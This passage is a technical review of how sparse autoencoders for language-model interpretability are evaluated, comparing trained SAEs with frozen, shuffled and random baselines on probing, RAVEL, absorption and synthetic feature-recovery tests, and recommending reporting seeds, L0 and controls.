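The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics are not enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

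Most of these results do not show that the baselines match trained SAEs. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, but no single baseline is close to the trained SAE on all of them. The frozen decoder comes nearest on sparse probing but falls well short on RAVEL. Across all layers, designs and baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds, a non-significant gap does not show that two SAEs perform equally well.

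The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction equal to 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature satisfies the limit, and its cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6. Unrelated directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent can learn a great deal about the feature within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a decoder has almost no chance of coming close to an arbitrary feature, but their calculation counts a feature as reachable only if its similarity with some starting direction is at least 0.8.

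Tighter limits are more informative. With the limit at 0.95, a latent's similarity with a perpendicular feature can be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the sparse probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681. These two scores are therefore weak measures of how accurate the decoder directions are.

Chanin's audit includes two controls that help to explain this. One shuffles the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents. The other gives the SAE random weights throughout, with a threshold that keeps L0 the same. (The audit used a reduced set of tasks here, so these scores are not comparable with those in the earlier tables.)

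| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | TPP | SCR | Automated interpretation | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder has no effect on either form of probing or on automated interpretation, because these tests use only the latents' activations. They can't detect a wrong decoder direction, which is why a frozen decoder does well on them. RAVEL and SCR scores do fall after shuffling. The TPP score falls too, but it varied by 0.029 between runs before shuffling, so that result is less certain.

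Using a random encoder lowered sparse probing scores with five latents by similar amounts in the two studies, 0.114 in Chanin's control and 0.118 with the frozen encoder. Chanin considers this a clear separation from the trained SAE, while Korznikov and colleagues call the frozen encoder competitive. They disagree mostly about the standard for comparison. A reader who knew that guessing would score 0.50, but not what the random SAE scored, might take a score of 0.74 as evidence of learning.

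Neither study measured cross-run consistency on its controls. Two frozen decoders with different seeds are unrelated sets of random directions, so their MMCS at this width would be about 0.1 if the directions are evenly spread. Unlike probing, consistency scores can therefore detect a decoder that has learned nothing.

### Reconstruction without recovery

Korznikov and colleagues also used synthetic data to check whether good reconstruction implies correct directions. In the easier of their two settings, all 3,200 features were equally common, about 20 were active at once, and the SAEs had the correct width and L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

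In the other setting, described earlier, where frequencies vary widely, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others less than 10%, mainly the most common ones. Explained variance therefore did not indicate which design had recovered more of the true features.

Matryoshka's poor result is surprising, because the same design has the least absorption in SAEBench's tests on Gemma 2 2B. One possible reason is that the features in this data were independent. Without general and specific features, a nested dictionary has no hierarchy to preserve and the usual kind of absorption cannot occur, so the test measures the design's drawbacks but not its main benefit.

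A lack of feature hierarchy cannot fully explain why Matryoshka came last, because it did so again when Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on SynthSAEBench, whose features do form hierarchies. Its MMCS was 0.31 with 20 active latents and 0.38 with 100, compared with 0.64 and 0.83 for TopK. Yet Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the benchmark's features best.

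The training procedure is a likely source of the conflict. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK does nearly as badly as Matryoshka, although it differs from TopK only in its batch-wide selection rule, which the Matryoshka SAEs share. The team explains this by saying that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. But such a large gap between similar designs could also mean that the settings, which the team carried over from its own synthetic data, suited TopK and not the others. Matryoshka's scores on SynthSAEBench had already proved sensitive to the training loss.

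Hedging may also contribute on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated. If Matryoshka SAEs replace some absorption with hedging, they can have low absorption scores and still recover directions poorly. Hedging does not explain the result for the independent features.

### Replies and counterexamples

Shi and colleagues interpret the frozen-baseline results as a limitation of particular metrics, not as evidence that dictionary learning fails in general. They point to a causal test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) that does separate a frozen decoder from trained SAEs. The test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The frozen decoder was much worse than the trained SAEs at controlling the model's answer through a few latents.

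*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) provides a stronger counterexample. It uses SAE latents to match corresponding items, such as formal mathematical statements or terms in different languages, and gives rare latents more weight. As a control, it replaces the trained encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. On formal mathematics, it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The random encoder also did worse than the model's unprocessed activations on every main task, so sparsity and weighting alone cannot explain the SAE's success.

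*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the later version of the random-transformer study described earlier, finds that automated interpretation and reconstruction scores often fail to separate trained language models from ones with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on Pythia-1B. The trained model scored clearly higher than the random one on sparse probing and SCR, slightly higher on automated interpretation, and lower on TPP. They caution that probes are less accurate on a random model to begin with (84% against 94%), which makes some of these scores hard to compare. They did not apply the absorption score, because it requires a model that represents first letters.

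### Reporting seeds, L0 and controls

These results support training each design with several seeds and reporting the spread as well as the average. Scoring one SAE repeatedly takes less compute, but it measures only the noise in the metric. If a study can train only one SAE per design, a gap between designs has to be at least as large as the minimum reliable difference to deserve attention.

SAEBench advises comparing designs over the same range of L0 values, and this applies to random controls too. A random encoder that lets more latents fire than the trained SAE is not a matched control, so Chanin tuned the random SAE's threshold until its L0 was 124.5, close to the original's 124.7.

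Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, and scoring them on every metric the developer cites as evidence of meaningful features. They advise judging the gap on each metric separately instead of giving an overall pass or fail. A shuffled decoder is a useful addition because it needs no training and immediately shows which metrics don't depend on the decoder.

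Such a control matters more for the absorption score than for most metrics, because an SAE with a frozen random decoder could get a perfect result. Among 73,728 evenly spread random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activation space, usually none would have a cosine similarity as high as 0.1 to a given letter's probe. Under the stricter of the published settings, no latent would count as absorbing, and the score would be 0. Under the settings listed in the SAEBench paper, every small positive contribution counts, so the same SAE would score close to 1. The trained encoder can still detect the letter, so the F1 score of the main latents would not reveal the problem. Reporting the share of the letter's direction that the main latents supply would, because that share is close to zero for random directions.
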